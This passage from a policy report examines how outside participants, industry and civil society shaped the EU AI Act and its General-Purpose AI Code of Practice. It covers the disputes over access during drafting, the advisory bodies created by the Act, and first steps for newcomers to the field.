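People who answered the White Paper consultation in 2020 could not have commented on the provisions for general-purpose models, because nobody had drafted them yet. Some may have raised similar concerns, but the questionnaire was about AI applications and their risks. Alliance members could still post about these models during the negotiations, but the expert group no longer existed by then.

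Loss of human control, one of the risks the AI Act now covers, is close to the concern in the draft guidelines' footnote on self-improving AGI. The draft may have made the idea more familiar in Brussels. But it is hard to credit the 2019 consultation with this part of the law, since its immediate result was that the experts cut the text on long-term risks to a footnote.

### What a match between a submission and a law can prove

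*AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) used the White Paper submissions to study what different groups wanted. It analysed 505 responses from organisations in the EU, leaving out private citizens and unidentified respondents. It averaged each organisation's answers, given on a scale from 1 to 5, to six questions about the risks of AI and six about possible requirements, such as human oversight.

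Businesses were less worried than other groups, with an average concern of 3.92 against 4.60 for NGOs. They also attached less importance to mandatory requirements, at 4.18 against 4.72. The gap was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. Still, every group's average was near the top of the scale, so even businesses rated mandatory rules as important.

Tallberg and colleagues measured preferences and left the question of influence to later research. Their results show why influence is difficult to establish. When nearly everyone supports some form of mandatory rules, a law with mandatory rules will match nearly every submission, including those no official read.

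In its comments on the draft Ethics Guidelines, ETNO, a telecoms industry association, asked the experts to include strong "proportionality and risk-based principles". The AI Act is a risk-based law, but that doesn't show that ETNO influenced it, because many others wanted the same thing and officials had their own reasons to concentrate on high-risk uses. Showing that ETNO made a difference would require evidence that the Commission would otherwise have done something else, such as an earlier draft or an official's account of why the text changed.

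*What Survives Legalisation* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, compares submissions with the final law more systematically. Lake used a set of rules to identify policy claims in 326 position papers from the White Paper consultation and grouped the papers into six clusters by the themes they emphasised. Lake then measured how closely each cluster resembled the White Paper and the final AI Act.

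Papers about oversight, risk categories and administrative responsibilities kept most of their similarity to the policy as it became law. Papers that stressed innovation or industry concerns lost the most, and those about rights were in between. Lake's explanation is that lawmakers can use a demand more easily if they can turn it into an enforceable duty. For example, unlike a hope that AI will serve society, a request for human oversight of a certain type of system can become an article of law.

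This is plausible, and it supports the advice to propose specific wording. But Lake is clear that similarity does not establish influence. A law contains more about procedures and authorities than a policy paper does, whatever anyone submitted. The analysis also compares themes rather than positions, so a company that objects to an oversight duty may look similar to an NGO that supports it.

The thesis also does not show that industry lost. If a company persuades lawmakers to delete a duty, the final Act contains no matching sentence, so this kind of comparison would miss the company's success. Any attempt to judge lobbying from the published text alone has the same problem. Smuha's account and the experts' written reply to commenters help fill the gap for the Ethics Guidelines, but no comparable record links particular forum posts to particular articles of the AI Act.

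### Who answers, and whether it matters

Individuals were the largest group of respondents in the 2020 consultation but a small minority in a later one. Before the first parts of the AI Act applied in February 2025, the Commission consulted on its definition of an AI system and on the banned practices. CEPS analysed the nearly 400 replies for the AI Office. Industry sent 47.2% of them and citizens 5.74%, according to *European Commission releases analysis of stakeholder feedback on AI definitions* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC).

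Roughly 23 citizens in the whole EU replied to the questionnaire. One likely reason is that it had 88 questions, many of them technical, and companies can pay someone to answer. This imbalance affects what officials learn, though it doesn't show that industry got the rules it wanted, because officials are not supposed to count replies as votes. If hundreds of companies explain how a definition would affect their software and two dozen citizens reply, officials will know much more about the costs of a rule than about the harms it might prevent. Because so few citizens reply, a well-argued response from one of them could stand out.

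In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 European policymakers, researchers and other specialists over two rounds in 2024. Most rated new forms of citizen participation, such as citizen panels, as highly desirable but much less likely to happen. In the first round, 45% named the lack of ways for citizens to participate as one of the most important gaps in the EU's approach. However, when respondents ranked priorities for AI governance, citizen participation came last.

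The sample is small, with only two respondents from industry in the first round and one in the second, so the percentages are rough. The comments are more informative. Several respondents warned against token participation, and one argued that it was "even more important" to define the mechanisms that citizens' input would feed into. The Alliance had such a mechanism only while the expert group existed. Respondents suggested that public input could still have an effect through the AI Office's consultations and the development of technical standards.

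## Who is heard on frontier AI rules, and other ways into the field

The AI Act deals with the most capable AI models in a few short articles. Providers of these models must assess and reduce risks, test the models, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, which 13 independent experts wrote between September 2024 and July 2025. Outsiders could comment on every draft, and individuals could take part without belonging to an organisation. But the companies that have to follow the rules had better access than anyone else.

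### Where the detailed rules are

Providers do not have to sign the Code. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* says that those that do get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Providers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

The Code is much more specific than the Act. The final text, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a company that signs to define tiers of risk and describe the safeguards it would need at each tier. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached.

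The Commission also issues guidelines on which models and companies the rules cover, and it consulted the public on them in spring 2025. Their scope matters because the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The experts who drafted the safety chapter assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, but they warned in an accompanying statement that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

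Since August 2026, the AI Office has also been able to enforce the rules. Companies that signed the Code have a Signatory Taskforce, whose fourth meeting covered the safety and copyright chapters, according to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum*. Others mostly have to wait for the next consultation or a revision of the Code to give input. The experts recommended regular reviews with outside input, for example every two years, which would put the first in 2027.

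### Who could join the drafting

The AI Office's call for participants was open from 30 July to 25 August 2024, so anyone on a long summer holiday could easily have missed it. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals applied, according to the European Commission's *Industry, academia and civil society contribute* (2024). The Commission also received almost 430 replies to a separate consultation, which the experts used for their first draft.

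The conditions below come from the European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024).

| Applicant | Link to the EU | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of general-purpose models | Existing or planned operations | Evidence that they provide such a model |
| Companies building on these models, and other industry groups | Existing or planned operations | A legitimate interest in the Code |
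| Academics and independent experts | None | Expertise in at least one of the topics |
| Civil society and rightsholder organisations | An office or other physical presence | A legitimate interest, and a wider group that they represent |

Organisations also had to be in the EU's Transparency Register, a public list of groups that lobby EU institutions. An American company could qualify if it planned to enter the European market, but an American charity needed a presence in the EU. The charity's researchers could still apply as individual experts. A relevant degree or research project could count as evidence of expertise, so even a recent graduate had some chance. Participants were unpaid.

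The Commission advertised the call on the European AI Alliance in a 2024 post, *Have Your Say on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI*. Members who applied could join a process with much more influence than the forum. For someone interested in frontier AI, this may have been the most useful thing the Alliance offered. According to the Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Futurium also hosted the form for comments on the draft, but only participants and official observers could use it.

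### How the drafting worked

Participants chose one or more of four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered how to assess systemic risks, how to reduce them, and how companies should manage them internally. The 13 experts chaired the groups, summarised the comments and wrote the drafts. After each draft, they held online meetings with the working groups, read written comments and met model providers in separate workshops.

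The first draft came out on 14 November 2024, and participants had two weeks to comment. The experts received 354 written submissions, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The second draft followed on 19 December, with comments due by 15 January. The third arrived on 11 March 2025, about three weeks later than planned, and participants had 19 days to respond, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

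CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reproduces a closing message in which the AI Office counted more than 1,400 stakeholders, 18 meetings and more than 1,600 responses to the three drafts. That is just over one response per stakeholder, so many of them probably commented once or not at all. People who sent careful comments on every draft had less competition than the number of stakeholders suggests.

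### The dispute over access

In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, published *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation of the drafting. It draws on interviews with participants, many of them anonymous, and on confidential lobby papers.

It found that model providers could talk directly to the experts in their workshops, while about 350 other organisations had to rely mainly on large online meetings. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the workshops' reported invitation list. In the large meetings, participants submitted questions beforehand and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves and sometimes had to apply to speak before seeing the document under discussion.

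The AI Office had promised to share minutes of the provider workshops with all participants, but the investigators' sources said it had not done so. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the rights organisation Article 19 said the groups heard that only minor changes were still possible by then. Providers were already due for their fourth round of workshops in late March, according to the timetable in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

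The Commission did not reply to the investigators before they published, but its spokesperson Thomas Regnier later rejected the criticism. He told Kroet, in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels".

The second part of that reply is hard to reconcile with the AI Office's call, which had announced the separate workshops nine months earlier. A better defence is that providers have to apply the Code and know details about their models that the drafters needed. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society. This is a fair reason to hold the workshops, but not to keep the minutes from everyone else.

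The investigators also questioned the choice of contractors. Wavestone, Intellera and CEPS helped the AI Office organise the process and, according to insiders, reviewed or summarised written comments. Wavestone was a Microsoft partner, Intellera belonged to a consultancy that worked with several model providers, and CEPS had large technology companies among its paying members. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest but could be a political problem. The investigators gave no example of a contractor distorting a comment.

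The complaints continued after the last comment period. In June, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) alleged that leading American companies had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz was a Commission director until that year and may have had good sources, but the article offers no documents to support the claim.

### Did outsiders change the safety chapter?

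The clearest match between an outside request and a change to the safety rules involves two companies. The second draft required providers to assess systemic risks but only to consider additional risks. The systemic risks included large-scale illegal discrimination and loss of human oversight, which is close to a concern that the Commission's earlier expert group had reduced to a footnote in 2019.

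Google and Microsoft asked in identical wording for the assessment of discrimination risks to become optional, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, and it did in the third draft. The second draft shows what the experts had planned before, but this doesn't prove that the companies caused the change. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general-purpose AI code* summarises the drafters' own explanation that the developer of a general-purpose model cannot know every use, so the businesses that build on the model should be responsible for uses that violate rights.

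5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) objected that making fundamental rights optional would also weaken other parts of the Code. External assessors would examine only the risks a provider had chosen to identify, and providers could refuse to tell European companies using their models about any other risks.

The final Code was a compromise on fundamental rights. The list of risks that providers must always assess still leaves them out, according to Gilbert + Tobin, but the drafters gave them more weight than in the third draft. The joint letter may have contributed to this, as may a letter to the Commission about the same problem from eight current and former members of the European Parliament. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that people who had drafted the Act pressed the Commission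 not to let the Code weaken it. The legislators' letter probably had more influence than the participants' letter, but no published evidence settles this.

Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice* gives the most favourable account by an outside participant. The non-profit, which works on responsible AI, contributed to all four working groups and commented on several drafts. It says most of its recommendations are reflected in the final Code and that feedback led the drafters to cover more kinds of systemic risk. It also welcomes the requirement for external evaluation of some models, which the industry had resisted. However, it doesn't point to any passage that the drafters wrote or changed because of its comments.

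The experts are no more specific in their own statement, where they say that the safety chapter incorporates feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts, but not whose feedback led to which changes. **No published account seems to trace a change in the safety chapter to a particular outside participant.** Outside participants may well have changed it, since the experts read hundreds of comments and revised the text three times. But nobody seems to have written an inside account of the Code like the one Smuha wrote of the Ethics Guidelines.

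Some participants doubted that it was worth taking part. Reporters Without Borders left the process, while others stayed because they feared the text would be weaker without them. One civil society representative told the investigators that by staying, groups let officials "rubber stamp" the result.

### The appointed advisers

The AI Act created two bodies through which outsiders advise on its enforcement. The European Commission appointed both on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Members serve two-year terms.

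The Scientific Panel has more power over frontier AI. It consists of 60 independent experts, including one to three from each country in the EU and the European Free Trade Association. At least 80% must come from these countries, which leaves at most 12 places for experts from elsewhere. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), applicants needed a PhD or equivalent experience and could not have conflicts of interest with AI providers.

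The panel can vote by simple majority to formally alert the AI Office that a model may pose a risk across the EU. The Office can then use its enforcement powers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). A third of the members can also ask the Office to request documents from a company, though the Office may refuse. Forum posts and consultation replies have no comparable legal effect.

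The Advisory Forum is larger and represents interests as well as expertise. Its 174 members were chosen from more than 700 applications. The Act requires the membership to balance commercial and non-commercial interests and, on the commercial side, small and large companies, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Advisory Forum* (2026) explains. The Forum gives opinions when the Commission or the member states' AI Board asks for them, and the Commission must consult it when requesting technical standards.

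ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) objects to how the Commission applied the balance rule. ECNL, a civil society organisation with a staff member on the Forum, counts 36 members from registered non-profits and concludes that only a fifth of the seats go to groups focused on rights and the public interest. The figure is useful but rough, because a non-profit is not always a rights group. Academics hold some of the other seats, so industry doesn't necessarily hold the remaining four-fifths.

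ECNL's complaint about timing is stronger. Applications closed in September 2025, and the Commission took almost nine months to announce the members. In April 2026, more than 35 organisations and researchers protested in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* (2026). During the delay, officials worked on guidelines for high-risk AI, and Parliament and Council negotiated the amendment to the Act, without advice from the body meant to bring in civil society.

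The Forum held its second meeting on 16 November 2026. Members adopted rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs, one from the Center for Democracy and Technology's European office for non-commercial interests and one from a Portuguese data analytics company for commercial interests. The AI Office reported on enforcement and recent developments, including the automation of AI research. Members then split into groups to discuss AI agents or AI companions, as described in the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. The Office had chosen these topics as possible subjects for the Forum's advice. Frontier AI is therefore on the agenda, but it is too early to say whether the advice will change anything.

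### The expert forum on frontier AI

In early 2026, the Commission also posted *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI* on the Apply AI Alliance, inviting European developers, investors, industrial companies and other experts to apply by 12 March. The forum was for senior people, but anyone interested could send a written statement.

The forum covers competitiveness, sovereignty and security, and does not draft rules for providers. More than 100 experts contributed to its first report, which the Commission summarised in *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* (2026). They said the most urgent priorities were computing infrastructure and the energy to power it. They also recommended easier access to capital, clearer law on training data, and work with trusted partners to secure European access to foreign models.

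The call mentioned "trustworthy" AI, so someone worried about loss of control could have sent a statement arguing that Europe's own frontier models should be safe. But the call was about how to help Europe build and obtain these models, so a proposal for stricter testing would have been better suited to a consultation on the AI Act.

### Other first steps for a newcomer

The table compares the Alliance with other ways to start. The times and conditions are typical ones, and applicants should check the current rules.

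| First step | Who can do it | Cost or pay | What it offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply AI Alliance | Anyone | Free; under an hour to join | Notices of calls and a place to publish |
| Helping an organisation with its replies | Members, staff or volunteers | Often unpaid; perhaps 5–20 hours per reply | Feedback from experienced people, and a text that officials receive |
| Commission traineeship | Graduates, mainly EU citizens | About five months full time, with a monthly grant | Experience inside the Commission, but no promise of a job |
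| Commission contract job | Usually EU citizens with a degree and two EU languages | Salary; about two months for the initial tests | Direct work on policy or enforcement |
| Policy fellowship | Depends on the programme; usually competitive | Often funded; from a few weeks to a year | Training, contacts and sometimes a placement |
| Think tank job | Usually people with some research or policy experience | Salary, or a paid or unpaid internship | Published work and regular contact with officials |

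Career advice from early 2024, when the AI Office was preparing to hire about 100 people, put a job at the Office first. It also suggested national authorities, think tanks, technical standards bodies and internships with members of the European Parliament, but did not mention the Alliance. No widely used career guide seems to recommend the forum, and nobody seems to have publicly credited it with getting them a job or a seat on an advisory body. This silence is weak evidence that the forum never helped, because few people write about how they first heard of an opportunity. Even so, applying for a traineeship is a better use of time than writing a series of forum posts.

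The AI Office may be a realistic goal for people with technical skills. In their 2025 statement, the experts behind the safety chapter called for 100 staff in its AI safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole. They also criticised the Commission's slow recruitment and said it needed to pay technical specialists more. Applicants may have to wait, and most people without EU citizenship will have to look elsewhere. Think tanks and some fellowships are more flexible, and experts from any country could apply to help draft the Code.

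Working for or representing an organisation also appears to be the usual way onto the appointed bodies. ECNL's Karolina Iwanska and both co-chairs of the Advisory Forum work for organisations with an interest in AI policy. OpenMined, which develops privacy technology, described Peter Ide-Kostic as representing it on the expert forum on frontier AI. These examples show the kind of employer from which the Commission selects its advisers, but they all involve people with established careers, so they don't show what a newcomer can expect after a year.

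Small organisations may benefit most from a newcomer's help. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that civil society groups often relied on one or two people to follow the whole drafting of the Code. Someone who could read a new draft in two days, list the changes and suggest three comments would have saved such a group much work. A student can offer to do this for the next consultation, ideally including a short analysis of an earlier draft as a sample.
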